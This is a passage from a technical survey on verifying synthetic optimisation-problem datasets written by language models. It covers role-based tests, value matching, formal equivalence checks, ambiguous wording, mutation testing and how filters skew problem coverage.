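Li and Hai call the first five kinds of fault in the table core errors, and their tests caught 56.1% of these with a reference. The tests do better when their conditions are met. For five kinds of fault, including omitted constraints and swapped rates, Li and Hai checked whether the relevant test applied to each faulty copy. The tests caught 70.0% of the 1,515 copies where it did and 23.5% of the 2,162 where it did not. The 70.0% covers a different set of faults from the 56.1%, so it is not the detection rate for core errors when the tests' conditions are met.

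The effect is clearest for omitted constraints. The zero-capacity test, or its counterpart for requirements, applied to 270 of the 846 copies with a missing constraint. The tests caught all 270, but only about 16% of the others.

The tests also detected 534 (40.4%) of the 1,321 faulty copies that kept the correct optimal value, all of which value matching would miss. Testing a model took about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds on average, so it would be practical to test every item in a pipeline.

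False alarms can lower accuracy when they lead a pipeline to discard correct models. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight candidate models for each MAMO EasyLP problem, and the most common optimal value became the answer. This vote was right on 43.6% of problems. Accuracy fell to 29.8% when candidates flagged by the threshold test were discarded before the vote, because the test removed many correct models. Filtering with Li and Hai's tests instead gave 42.4%.

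### Faults that remain invisible

Some changes to a model cannot affect any of these tests. Doubling the whole objective is one of them, but it is harmless.

Tests also cannot detect a constraint that never limits the solution in any of them. For example, the workshop model might contain an invented limit of 500 items in total. If no test increased storage and labour enough for that limit to matter, the model would produce exactly the same results as the faithful one. A firm that later expanded its workshop could still get a wrong plan. More tests can widen the range of settings examined, but any fixed set covers only a limited range.

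Many unit errors also pass. Suppose a model uses 1,500 hours of labour instead of the stated 150. More labour still cannot reduce its profit, and returns still diminish. Setting the labour supply to zero still leaves no labour, because ten times zero is zero. Li and Hai prove that when the tests have no reference model, every test of a single number can miss an error of this form. The exchange test can catch such an error if the number belongs to one of two interchangeable items, but not here, because the labour supply belongs to the whole workshop.

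Tests can miss an invented constraint even when it changes some results. The workshop model with an extra limit of 75 chairs gives the wrong optimum at 120 hours. But its profit never falls as labour increases, its returns diminish, and in the zero-capacity tests it is infeasible whenever the faithful model is. It passes every test that applies to it because each one checks a general property that both models share.

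The tests are also weak at checking constraints that contain no number from the text. In the bakery problem, a depot can ship crates only if the bakery pays to operate it. Li and Hai removed this rule for the Brook depot, so the model's plan could use Brook without including its $610 operating cost. The optimum fell to $2,150, but no test flagged the error. The tests did catch another planted error in the same model, in which Brook's capacity and one store's requirement were swapped. Raising the supposed capacity made the model infeasible, and raising the supposed requirement made the plan cheaper.

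ReLoop has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues describe an IndustryOR problem about making boats, planes, trains and trucks from limited wood and steel. The written model requires at least as many planes as boats, while the program requires at least as many boats as planes. The best plan makes 89 trains and nothing else, so both give the correct value of 623, and ReLoop passed the program.

Faulty models can pass the tests, so the tests do not give an error bound. The share of faults they miss depends on which faults the language model tends to make.

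### When a language model assigns the roles

In the experiments with planted faults, the roles came from expert annotations. A pipeline that generates new problems has none, so Li and Hai use a language model to list each number with its value, its role and the item it belongs to. Their program checks that every value appears in the text. A language model then writes the optimisation model, referring to each number by its label so that the tests can change it.

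A wrong role can make the tests flag a faithful model. If the language model labels "two hours per table" as a capacity, the direction test will check that more hours per table help the workshop. In the faithful model, more hours per table lower the profit, so the test will flag the model.

Wrong roles caused most of the 155 flags that the tests raised on NL4Opt candidates with the right value. Li and Hai reviewed all 155, using a language model first and then human checks of the important or uncertain cases and a sample of the rest:

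| Finding | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The test found a real misuse of a number | 5 | 3.2% |
| The role was wrong, but the model had another defect | 31 | 20.0% |
| The role was wrong and the model was faithful | 119 | 76.8% |

Only 23.2% of these flags were on models with a structural defect, and in most of those cases the test had failed for a reason unrelated to the defect. A repair based on the test's explanation would usually have changed the wrong thing.

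Li and Hai reduced the false alarms by skipping a direction or curvature test when the model uses a number in a place that conflicts with the number's assigned role. They also changed how the exchange test pairs items. These changes reduced the 155 flags to 13. The share of all NL4Opt flags that fell on models with a wrong value rose from 62.7% to 92.0%, but the tests caught fewer of those models. A language model that misuses a number may put it in a place that now causes the test to be skipped.

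The zero-capacity test needs a reference model to confirm that the problem should become infeasible. The model under test cannot confirm this, because if it omits the sales limit, it stays feasible when the limit is zero, and nothing else in the pipeline shows that this is wrong. Detection of omitted constraints therefore falls to 0.0% without a reference. With a reference, the test is less useful, because a pipeline could also compare the two models' optimal values at many settings.

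Discarding the models that the tests flag does little to reduce the share that are wrong. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 5,769 models for four benchmarks, and 65.9% of them had the wrong optimal value. The tests flagged 778 of the models with a wrong value and 316 of those with the right value. Discarding all the flagged models would have reduced the share with a wrong value only to 64.7%.

The tests gave better results when a stronger language model wrote the optimisation models. When DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote them, the tests flagged 17 models on MAMO ComplexLP, and all 17 had the wrong value. On NL4Opt, where nearly all of its models had the right value, the version of the tests with fewer false alarms flagged only one.

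A failed test still proves that the optimisation model conflicts with the assigned roles, and anyone can confirm this by repeating the solver runs. It proves the model wrong only if the roles are right. If a language model assigned the roles, either could be wrong, and someone has to read the problem description to find out. Checking the roles this way is easier than checking a whole model, because the role list is short and mostly restates the description.

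Pipelines that start from an optimisation model could keep more of the guarantee. In OptMATH, the model that AutoFormulator rebuilds could be tested against the original, and each number's role is already known from the generator. If the rebuilt workshop model omitted the sales limit, setting the limit to zero would reveal the omission even at 150 hours, where value matching misses it. The pipeline would need to match each number in the rebuilt model with its counterpart in the original, and the original would have to be correct.

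## Can problems be made correct by construction or proved correct?

A pipeline that starts from an optimisation model can check everything it produces later against that model. Code can choose the numbers and a solver can compute the optimum without a language model. Mistakes become possible when a language model puts the mathematics into words. A proof can show that an optimisation model rebuilt from those words is equivalent to the original, but it cannot determine what an ambiguous sentence means.

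### Starting from a known optimum

A generator can choose the optimal plan first and build the problem around it. For the workshop, it could pick 50 tables and 50 chairs, then set the storage and labour limits to the 100 items and 150 hours that plan uses. To get the profits, it multiplies both constraints by positive numbers and adds the left sides. Multiplying each by 10 gives the workshop's profits of $30 and $20, and the same sum proves, as before, that no plan can earn more than the chosen plan's $2,500. The generator can add any constraint that the plan meets, such as the 60-table sales limit, without changing the optimum.

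*Toward a Trustworthy Optimization Modeling Agent via Verifiable Synthetic Data Generation* (Lima, Phan and colleagues, 2025) constructs every training problem with a known optimal solution. The pipeline starts from a structured set of symbols and produces a description, a mathematical formulation and solver code. A "teacher" language model then writes step-by-step solutions in several modelling languages for another model to imitate. The pipeline filters these solutions automatically by checking them against the known optimum. If the optimum for a workshop problem is $2,500, for example, a program that returns $2,800 must be wrong.

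The agent that Lima and colleagues trained this way had the highest accuracy on six of seven benchmarks, so the data were useful. But their claim of "full verifiability" applies most directly to the symbolic problem and its optimum. A teacher's solution that left out the sales limit would still return $2,500, as would a faithful model of a description that omitted it.

### How often do descriptions lose information?

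For *OR-LLM-Bench*, Gao, Ge and colleagues generated large problems with certified answers, and they describe a fuller pipeline in *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026). For the pipeline's simplest problems, code picks a plan and sets limits that the plan meets with room to spare, which guarantees that the problem is feasible. For instance, a plan of 40 tables and 40 chairs needs 80 spaces and 120 hours, so limits of 100 spaces and 150 hours would allow it. A solver then finds the optimum.

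The pipeline has two ways to write the description. In direct translation, GPT-5 puts every number into prose, and a further step checks the text against the data. In the template method, GPT-5 receives only the names and dimensions of the data and writes text with placeholders, which code fills in. GPT-5 therefore cannot miscopy a number, but it can still write "at least" before a placeholder where "at most" is correct.

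Gao and colleagues measured how well language models read these descriptions, and their results also put an upper bound on how many descriptions are seriously wrong. The coefficients are random decimals, so a model that reaches the right optimum from the text alone has almost certainly found the right numbers in it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right optimum for 223 of 248 directly translated problems, so at most 25 descriptions (10%) had a fault that changed the optimum. Probably far fewer did, because nine of the 25 failures were programs that did not run.

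In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote 50 descriptions and GPT-5 attempted each problem twice. Only one of the 100 attempts failed, so GPT-5 solved every problem at least once. GPT-5 had scored 96% on the original descriptions of these 50 problems but 88% on the full set, so they may have been easier than average. Neither test would reveal a missing constraint that did not change the optimum.

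When reading a problem with 12 variables and 13 constraints, GPT-5 copied one coefficient into a constraint where it did not belong, which changed the optimum only slightly, from 581.41 to 580.06. A language model could make the same mistake when writing a description.

Long descriptions are harder to check. In *OR-LLM-Bench*, GPT-5 nano's performance on one task fell by more than half once the text passed about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The later paper compared small and large versions of three kinds of problem, keeping the structure of each the same. Average accuracy fell from 83% on the small versions to 68% on the large ones for GPT-5, and from 72% to 11% for GPT-5 nano. A pipeline that has a language model rebuild each problem from its description, as OptMATH does after back-translation, could therefore reject many good long problems.

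Keeping the numbers in a separate data file avoids much of this difficulty. On 150 problems of three kinds, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 83.3% with the data in the prompt and 100% when its program could read the data from a file. Accuracy was still 98.7% when irrelevant text was added to restore the prompt's original length, so the gain came from not having to copy the numbers.

### OPT-Engine's rewording step

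*OPT-Engine* uses a language model later than the other pipelines. It covers ten classes of problem, including production planning, knapsack problems and delivery tours. For each problem, code draws the numbers and redraws them if the problem is infeasible. A solver program written for the problem's class computes the optimum, and a fixed template states the problem in plain English. A language model then rewords this statement as a business story.

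A language-model judge and a set of rules compare the story with the plain statement, and the language model rewrites the story until a version passes. The paper says that this guarantees consistency. Rules can confirm that the 60 in the workshop's sales limit is still there, but if the judge has to decide whether "at most" has kept its meaning, consistency depends on the judge's false acceptance rate. Because retries are unlimited, a problem whose story is hard to write correctly is kept and retried until some version passes.

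The benchmark's results again limit how many descriptions can be wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2, using a solver, found the optimum of every network-flow problem in a test at three levels of difficulty, so none of those descriptions can have had a fault that moved the optimum by more than about 0.1%. On the hardest delivery tours it succeeded 80% of the time, and the failures could have come from the descriptions, the modelling or the code.

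| Pipeline | Fixed by code or a solver | Written by a language model | Fault that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima and colleagues | Symbolic problem and optimum | Step-by-step solutions | A wrong solution with the right optimum |
| Gao and colleagues, direct translation | Model, numbers and optimum | The whole description | A wrong number or a missing rule |
| Gao and colleagues, templates | Model, optimum and the numbers in the text | Wording around the placeholders | A wrongly worded rule |
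| *OPT-Engine* | Model, optimum and a plain statement | The reworded story | A changed meaning that the checks miss |

### Comparing models as graphs

Value matching is a weak way to compare a rebuilt model with the original. Formal methods compare the models themselves, and the simplest checks whether they have the same structure under different names. Each variable and each constraint becomes a point in a graph. A line joins each variable to every constraint that contains it, and is marked with the variable's coefficient in that constraint. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other.

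*ORGEval* tests for this with the Weisfeiler–Lehman method, which labels every point, repeatedly extends each label with those of its neighbours, and compares the two final collections of labels. The method is fast but can fail to distinguish different problems. Suppose a manager must choose as many of six projects as possible, but some pairs conflict. In one version the conflicts form a single ring of six, and in another they form two rings of three. Every project conflicts with two others in both versions, so the labels never differ, even though the manager can choose three projects in the first version and only two in the second.

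*ORGEval* includes a proof that the method is always right for graphs whose symmetries meet a condition called "symmetric decomposable". It also includes an algorithm that checks for this condition. At least one of the two project graphs must fail the condition.

Isomorphism is stricter than equivalence. Adding a redundant limit of 70 tables to the workshop model changes its graph but not the plans it allows. When Gao and colleagues compared programs that had reached the right optimum with the original models, 90.5% were isomorphic after standardisation, and a further check showed that another 2.6% were equivalent. The remaining 6.8% looked different, but a manual inspection found only harmless rearrangements. One program replaced −5.4x ≥ −9.34 with x ≤ 1.73. The exact limit is about 1.7296, so an exact proof of equivalence would fail even for these two constraints.

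### Mappings and exact proofs

Two models can describe the same decisions with different variables. One workshop model might use the number of tables, t, and the number of chairs, c, while another uses t and the total number of items, n = t + c. Zhu and Xu describe a method called EquivaMap, in which a language model proposes a mapping between the variables, such as c = n − t in this example, and the method then verifies that the mapping preserves feasibility and optimality.

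The guarantee from such a check depends on which plans it covers. *SOVER* (2026) defines two formulations as equivalent if a mapping turns the optimal plans of one into the optimal plans of the other. This definition correctly accepts a model that states profit in cents instead of dollars. But at 150 hours, it also accepts the workshop model that omits the sales limit, because 50 tables and 50 chairs is the only optimal plan with or without the limit.

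In *ORSMT*, Zhang and colleagues use a stronger definition that covers every feasible plan. They rely on a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. It searches for three things:

- a plan that the first model allows and the second forbids
- a plan that the second model allows and the first forbids
- two plans that the objectives rank differently.

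If both models are feasible and the solver proves that none of these exists, the models match. For the workshop model without a sales limit, the solver could return 70 tables and 10 chairs, which is infeasible in the faithful model. This reveals the missing limit even at 150 hours, where both models have the same optimal value.

The proof holds only for the numbers in the problem. For the workshop model with an invented limit of 500 items, the SMT solver correctly reports a match, because the limit changes nothing when there are only 100 storage spaces. If the storage and labour limits were left as unknowns, the solver could find a difference, for example at 600 spaces and 1,000 hours. Unknown labour times per table would be harder, because they would be multiplied by the number of tables, which is also unknown.

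With a ten-second limit, the method reached a decision on 94.6% of 3,034 problems, including all 1,508 with one to four constraints but only four of the 14 with 1,000 or more. The result also depends on correctly translating the models and matching their variables.

A proof assistant such as Lean can handle more general statements, because a theorem can cover every value of a parameter. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. *FLARE* (2026) uses Claude Code to write Lean proofs that one mixed-integer model is a valid reformulation of another. A proof can take five to ten minutes, and failing to find one does not show that the models differ. The guarantee also requires a faithful translation into Lean. In *FLARE*'s main experiment, a language-model judge audited every translation, and people reviewed some of them.

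| Method | What it can establish | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| *ORGEval* | The same structure under different names, for suitable graphs | A generated model and a reference model |
| EquivaMap | A mapping preserves feasibility and optimality | Two formulations |
| *SOVER* | The same optimal plans under a mapping | Two formulations |
| *ORSMT* | The same feasible plans and ranking, for fixed numbers | A written model and its program |
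| ModelEquivBench | Separate relations, such as equal feasible plans | A generated model and a reference model |
| *FLARE* | One model is a valid reformulation of another | Two formulations translated into Lean |

All these methods need a second model to compare against, and the value of a match depends on where that model came from. In *ORSMT*, it is usually the written model produced by the same language model that wrote the program. After automatic repairs, the written model and the program provably matched in 16,053 of 18,204 outputs. Only 7,308 of those matched outputs had the correct answer, so in more than half of the matches both the model and the program were for the wrong problem.

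### Letting a language model propose the proof

A language model can help with a proof without needing to be trusted. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the safety of moving systems such as robots. The language model proposes a certificate, which is a formula that proves the system safe if the formula meets certain conditions. SMT solvers and Lean then check those conditions.

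In one example, the system has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). The language model proposed rules for controlling the system and the formula

W = 1 − x₁² − x₂²,

which is positive inside a circle of radius 1. The proof has four conditions. The controls must stay within their allowed range, W must be at least zero wherever the system can start, and W must be negative throughout the unsafe region. Finally, W must be increasing wherever it equals zero, so that the system turns back whenever it reaches the circle.

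SMT solvers proved the first three conditions but ran out of time on the fourth. A language model then tried to prove it in Lean. Two attempts failed because of a wrong lemma name and a mismatched argument, and Lean accepted the third. The method verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems, compared with 63 when the language model made only one proposal and received no feedback. SMT solvers alone could not finish the checks for 22 of the 81.

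The language model could write only the body of each Lean proof. It could not change the statement to prove, add assumptions beyond Lean's standard ones or leave a step unproved. A poor proposal could therefore waste time but could not produce a false guarantee unless the checking software had an error.

The same division of work suits optimisation problems. A language model could propose multiplying both the workshop's storage and labour constraints by 10 and adding them, and a few lines of code could confirm that this proves the $2,500 limit. If the model proposed 20 and 0 instead, the sum would be 20t + 20c ≤ 2,000. The code would reject this proposal because the coefficient of t, 20, is less than the $30 profit on each table.

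The protection disappears if the language model also writes the statement to prove. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that write formal specifications for Java programs, mostly with language models. Of 14,936 specifications that passed a formal verifier, 22.7% made no claim about the program's result. Those proofs were valid but did little to show that the program did its job. Similarly, a language model that translated the workshop's description into formal requirements could leave out the sales limit, and an optimisation model without the limit would then provably meet every listed requirement.

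### When "the difference" has two meanings

In the MAMO EasyLP item about a retail manager, the recorded answer depends on how the reader interprets one phrase. The manager allocates whole units of resources to purchasing (x), sales (y) and logistics (z), at $5, $3 and $4 a unit, and wants the lowest total cost. The limits are:

- x + y ≤ 1,000 and y + z ≤ 800
- x ≤ 500, y ≤ 300 and z ≤ 200.

The description also requires "the difference in resource allocation between purchasing and logistics" to be at least 200 units.

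Read as a signed difference, this means x − z ≥ 200, so x is at least 200 + z. The cost is then

5x + 3y + 4z ≥ 5(200 + z) + 3y + 4z = 1,000 + 3y + 9z.

Since y and z cannot be negative, the minimum is $1,000, with 200 units for purchasing and none for the other departments.

Read as an absolute difference, the condition also allows z − x ≥ 200. In that case z is at least 200 + x, and the cost is

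5x + 3y + 4z ≥ 5x + 3y + 4(200 + x) = 800 + 9x + 3y.

The minimum is now $800, with 200 units for logistics, exactly its limit, and none for the others.

Both calculations are complete proofs, and a solver or proof assistant could confirm either one. The role-based tests don't distinguish the two readings, because raising the 200 never lowers the cost under either. Wu and colleagues adopted the absolute reading when they corrected the benchmark, which is natural, but the word order could also suggest subtracting logistics from purchasing. The stated purpose, "to ensure a balanced operation", helps little, since a rule that keeps two departments at least 200 units apart does not balance them.

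The same ambiguity can go unnoticed when both readings give the same optimum. The sample training item from *Step-Opt* about splitting vehicles between operations A and B requires a "difference" of at least 60 between double A's vehicle count and B's count. Wu and colleagues' program treats this as an absolute difference, but it could also mean that double A's count must exceed B's by at least 60. With vehicles costing $400 for A and $300 for B, the cheapest plan under either reading is 30 vehicles for A and none for B, at $12,000. If a vehicle for B cost $100, the absolute reading would allow 60 vehicles for B at $6,000, while the other reading would still require $12,000.

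### Ways to reduce ambiguity

A controlled language has fixed sentence patterns, each with one mathematical meaning. A pipeline could use "purchasing must receive at least 200 units more than logistics" for the signed condition and "purchasing and logistics must differ by at least 200 units, in either direction" for the absolute one. Code could then translate the description back into constraints without a language model. *OPT-Engine* already produces a similar plain statement of each problem before rewording begins.

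However, real users do not write this way, so a language model trained only on such text might struggle with their requests. More elaborate wording does not always make a problem harder to model, though. In an *OPT-Engine* experiment with three versions of the same problems, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy stayed about the same as the wording became more complex, but fell when the researchers added unusual constraints, such as a backpack that can carry 2 kg less if it contains a particular item.

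Several independent readings can reveal an ambiguity if the readers disagree. Suppose each reader has an 80% chance of choosing the absolute difference. Five independent readers would all choose the same meaning about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵), and the ambiguity would then go unnoticed. Language models that share habits of interpretation would agree more often.

A majority vote would hide the disagreement, because the pipeline would keep the more common reading and leave the description unchanged. Lima and colleagues' agent uses a majority vote to compare solutions in different modelling languages. This can catch coding mistakes, but a misreading of the description can appear in every language. In *ORSMT*, Zhang and colleagues tried a vote among revised models that had passed their formal checks. Of 1,905 outputs whose model and program had originally disagreed, 50.9% ended up both matched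 and correct, compared with 49.6% for their best method without a vote.

Asking a person works best when that person has a real decision to make. *Augmenting Operations Research with Auto-Formulation of Optimization Models From Problem Descriptions* (Ramamonjison, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that suggests a formulation and lets the user check and edit it. Formally comparing two readings of the problem could make checking easier by finding a plan that only one of them allows. A retail manager may not want to inspect constraints, but can easily say whether logistics could receive 200 units while purchasing receives none.

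When a sentence in a synthetic problem is ambiguous, there is no manager to ask what it means. If the pipeline started from an optimisation model, that model determines the intended meaning, and a reviewer can check whether the description conveys it. If the description came first, there may be no intended meaning, so the reviewer has to choose one and rewrite the sentence to express it. Changing only the recorded answer from $1,000 to $800 would leave the sentence ambiguous.

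## Can a pipeline guarantee coverage?

A pipeline can guarantee that its tests detect every fault on one list, and that its dataset contains a chosen number of problems of each type on another. Neither guarantee covers unlisted faults or problem types. Problem coverage is also hard to maintain, because checks can remove some kinds of correct problem more often than others.

### Planting faults to score a set of tests

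In software engineering, mutation testing means estimating fault coverage by planting errors. The mutation score is the share of planted errors that the tests detect. Zadorojniy and colleagues adapted the method to optimisation models, using language-model agents. One agent reads the problem description and defines a common format for inputs and answers, so that the same tests can run on models with different variables. Another agent writes the tests. For the workshop, a test might require the plan to earn $2,500 and include no more than 60 tables. A third agent writes an optimisation model, and ordinary code runs the tests on it. If the model fails, the agents write new tests and a new model. Finally, a mutation agent plants a fault in one constraint, and the tests run again.

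The group tried this twice on each of 97 problems from the NLP4LP benchmark. When o1-preview played every role, the tests detected 76% of the planted faults. When GPT-4o wrote the models instead, they detected 69%. For M independent planted faults, the paper gives a margin of error of

√( ln(2/δ) / 2M )

at a confidence of 1 − δ. With 194 faults and 95% confidence, the margin is 9.8 percentage points, so the difference between 76% and 69% could be due to chance.

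The agent that writes the model can see the tests, so a misreading in the tests can carry over to the model. By the group's own count, about 87 of the 97 final models were right. A fault planted in one of the other ten or so is weak evidence about the tests, because that model was already wrong.

A smaller trial ran the tests on nine models from outside the workflow that wrote the tests. Two of the models were wrong. One had a reversed inequality, and the other allowed fractions where the answer had to be a whole number. The tests rejected both, but they also rejected two of the seven correct models, so they are not sound. Two wrong models are too few to establish a detection rate, because tests that caught only a quarter of wrong models would still catch both about 6% of the time.

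### A bound based on binding constraints

A constraint is binding if the optimal plan leaves no slack in it. The workshop's optimal plan, 50 tables and 50 chairs, fills all 100 storage spaces and takes all 150 hours, so the storage and labour constraints are binding, while the sales limit and the customer's order are not.

Zadorojniy and colleagues prove that if d of a model's m constraints are binding, the tests detect a fault in one randomly chosen constraint with a probability of at least d/m. For the workshop, ignoring the condition that the number of chairs cannot be negative, the minimum is 2/4, or 50%.

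The proof assumes that the tests check the optimal plan or its value, and that any fault in a binding constraint makes the optimal plan infeasible. Tightening a constraint has this effect. For example, the workshop cannot make 50 tables and 50 chairs with only 99 storage spaces. But the second assumption fails when a constraint is omitted, because every plan that was feasible before remains feasible.

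The bound can therefore be much too high for omissions. Suppose the workshop could sell at most 50 tables instead of 60. The best plan would be the same, but three of the four constraints would be binding, which gives a bound of 75%. Yet a model that left out the sales limit, the labour limit or the customer's order would return the same plan and the same $2,500. Only omitting the storage limit would change the result, so the tests would detect 25% of omissions.

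Another theorem in the paper states that planting more faults in a model never makes detection less likely, so single faults are the hardest to find. Its proof assumes that a second fault cannot hide the first, but it sometimes can. In the original workshop, raising the storage limit to 110 increases the profit to $2,600, which a test of the profit would detect. Also lowering the labour limit to 140 returns the profit to $2,500 (30 tables and 80 chairs), so the same test would miss both faults.

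### Why a high score covers only the planted faults

A mutation score is an average, so it depends on the mix of planted faults. Li and Hai's tests caught every model that confused maximising with minimising, but fewer than half of those with an omitted constraint. Planting more faults of the first kind would have raised the overall score without improving the tests. Zadorojniy and colleagues planted faults only in constraints, so their score of 76% does not measure how well the tests detect wrong objectives or variable types.

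Research on ordinary programs shows how much a test suite's score depends on the choice of faults. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a language model read a program's existing tests before planting faults in it. The paper reports rates of 87.7% and 79.1% on two sets of programming problems for verified faults, which pass all the existing tests but fail a larger set. The existing tests therefore catch none of these faults, even if they catch many simpler ones. Wang and Deng (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, warn that methods based on a fixed set of example faults can miss faults specific to a program and may produce faults that don't resemble real bugs.

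A pipeline could instead plant the faults that experts have found in language models' work, such as missing capacity limits and reversed objectives. The score would then be more relevant, but a new language model might make different mistakes.

Even a perfect set of tests may score below 100%, because some planted changes are harmless, such as a redundant limit of 70 tables in the workshop model. Someone has to decide whether each undetected change is harmless or reveals a gap in the tests.

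A pipeline can give a precise guarantee if its documentation states how it plants faults. Suppose a program draws 299 faults at random from a fixed procedure and the tests detect all of them. By the same calculation as for an audit, we can say with 95% confidence that the tests detect more than 99% of the faults the procedure would produce.

### How filters change the mix of problems

A filter can make a type of problem rarer because more problems of that type are wrong, or because the checker rejects more of the correct ones. Suppose a pipeline generates 500 ordinary problems, 90% of them correct, and 500 that merge two problems into one, 40% of them correct. A checker that accepts 95% of correct problems (s = 0.95) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2) accepts about 438 ordinary problems and 250 merged ones. The share of merged problems falls from 50% to 36%, but only because more of them were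 wrong. Merged problems make up 31% of the correct problems both before and after filtering.

If the checker accepted 60% of correct merged problems, perhaps because they are longer, it would discard 80 of the 200. Merged problems would then make up 22% of the correct items in the dataset. Anyone who inspected only the accepted items would not see this loss.

Wu and colleagues report how many items from each of Step-Opt-Instruct's five prompts passed the checks. They also trained LLaMA-3-8B on 2,000 items per run, each time leaving out the items from one prompt. When trained on items from all five prompts, the model solved 36.0% of the problems in MAMO ComplexLP.

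| Prompt | Surviving items | MAMO ComplexLP accuracy without these items |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust parameters | 2,123 | 26.1% |
| Change the field | 2,077 | 20.4% |
| Change or add a constraint | 1,716 | 19.9% |
| Alter the objective | 1,242 | 25.1% |
| Merge two problems | 455 | 33.6% |

Wu and colleagues call the counts "survival rates" and conclude that merged problems are the hardest to get past the checks. This is plausible, but they do not report how many times the pipeline ran each prompt. The survival rate for merged problems would be 27% if the pipeline ran the merging prompt 1,680 times, a fifth of the 8,400 iterations, but 90% if it ran it only 506 times.

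The counts also conflict with the size of the dataset, since they add up to 7,613 and the pipeline kept only 4,464 items. They may come from another run or include some items more than once, so they cannot be used to calculate acceptance rates.

The training results show that the mix of items matters. Without the items that change or add a constraint, the model solved 34 fewer of the 211 problems, although it trained on the same number of items. Leaving out merged problems reduced the number solved by only five, but merged problems make up 6% of the surviving items, so there was little to remove. Each figure apparently comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

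### What value matching discards

OptMATH's value matching rejected about 40% of an initial set of roughly 120,000 problems. Lu and colleagues found that the problem descriptions had a similar distribution of lengths before and after filtering, and concluded that the filter introduced no length bias. Similar lengths do not show whether the filter removed more delivery-route problems than diet problems, because problems of different types can be equally long.

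The filter appears to discard some hard problems. Lu and colleagues selected some of the rejected items, filtered them further and published them as a benchmark of hard problems. About 68% of the benchmark's problems are mixed-integer programmes, compared with 11% of NL4Opt's. Their best model, trained on the accepted items, solved 95.9% of NL4Opt but only 34.7% of this benchmark.

Value matching rejects faulty problems, but it also rejects correct ones that are too hard for AutoFormulator, so the dataset contains fewer examples of what the language model most needs to learn. Some rejections were still justified, since the OptiMind reviewers found many faulty or unclear problems in the benchmark.

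A stronger solver may reduce the loss. In *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved the numbers in OptMATH problems into separate data files and checked the results in three stages. First, they applied fixed rules, which 88.2% of the items passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the remaining items with the originals and passed 86.2% of them. Finally, Claude Opus 4.8 had three attempts to reproduce the known optimum of each item still left, and succeeded for 82.1%. About 62% of the original items passed all three stages. They used their strongest model for the last stage so that a failure would indicate a broken item. But Claude Opus 4.8 solved only 60.2% of OptMATH's hard benchmark in one attempt, so it probably failed on some sound items too.

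Lu and colleagues also use a two-dimensional map as evidence of problem coverage. On it, OptMATH's problems surround those of other benchmarks. Such maps can be misleading if they are based on the wording of the problems. In *OptSkills*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mapped one set of problems in two ways. Problems of different types overlapped heavily when mapped by their original text, but formed separate groups when mapped by abstract summaries of their variables, constraints and objective. On a map based on wording, the workshop problem could be far from a hospital problem with the same constraints, so a wide spread may reflect varied stories instead of varied mathematics.

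### Evidence from programming

Researchers have studied the drawbacks of strict filtering more in programming. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B language model on synthetic programs that had passed tests written by another language model. Every training set contained the same number of synthetic programs, so the comparisons reflect which programs the filter kept.

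Requiring each program to pass two tests instead of one improved the trained model by three percentage points, but requiring three or four made it worse. According to a language model's difficulty ratings, stricter filters had removed hard problems disproportionately. In a separate comparison, training sets with 40% hard problems gave results six points better than sets with 20%.

Many of the discarded programs may have been correct. Programming experts wrote new tests for 300 of the programs, including 100 that had failed the synthetic tests. Of those 100, 49% passed the tests written by junior experts. Those tests could have missed faults, so 49% may overstate the share of correct programs.

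Looser checks recovered some of this material. Gureja and colleagues report gains of two to four points from accepting programs that passed most of their tests or from having a language model choose the solutions. The benefit depended on the quality of the tests. On one hard benchmark, reducing the pass mark from 100% to 70% raised the score when the tests were thorough but lowered it by half a point when they were simple.

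Correctness still mattered. When the group trained on two sets of solutions to the same 41,000 problems, the solutions that had passed the tests gave results three points better than those that had failed.

For optimisation problems, these results support keeping a rejected item until someone knows why it failed, but not relaxing a filter meant to limit errors. A program that fails a valid test is wrong for some input, so a pipeline that accepts such programs cannot guarantee a dataset with almost no errors, even if training on them improves the language model.

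Experts can estimate how many correct problems a filter wrongly rejects by auditing a random sample of its rejections. If they examine 59 rejected routing problems and find that all are faulty, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rejected routing problems are correct. A separate sample for each problem type would show whether the filter wrongly rejects some types more often than others.

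### From textbook problems to industrial ones

A dataset can include many types of textbook problem and still prepare a language model poorly for industrial work. *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MIPLIB-NL, a set of 223 problems based on optimisation models from the MIPLIB 2017 library. Practitioners submitted most of these models, and researchers use them to compare solvers. The library stores each model as a long list of constraints with no description.

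Experts worked out what each optimisation model was for and grouped its repeated constraints into rules, such as "for each facility and time period". They then wrote a description from the rules and put the numbers in data files. A language model could improve the wording but not change the content. To check the result, several language models tried to rebuild each optimisation model from the description and files. If they all failed, experts reviewed the problem and could keep it, so the hardest problems were not automatically discarded.

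The table gives the share of problems that some of the 14 tested systems solved in one attempt.

| System | NL4Opt | MAMO EasyLP | MIPLIB-NL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORLM, 8B | 77.1% | 88.8% | 0.6% |
| SIRL, 32B | 87.9% | 98.9% | 1.4% |
| OptMATH, 32B | 79.4% | 96.7% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.6% | 90.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8% | 93.6% | 39.1% |
| Average of all 14 | 78.8% | 91.8% | 17.9% |

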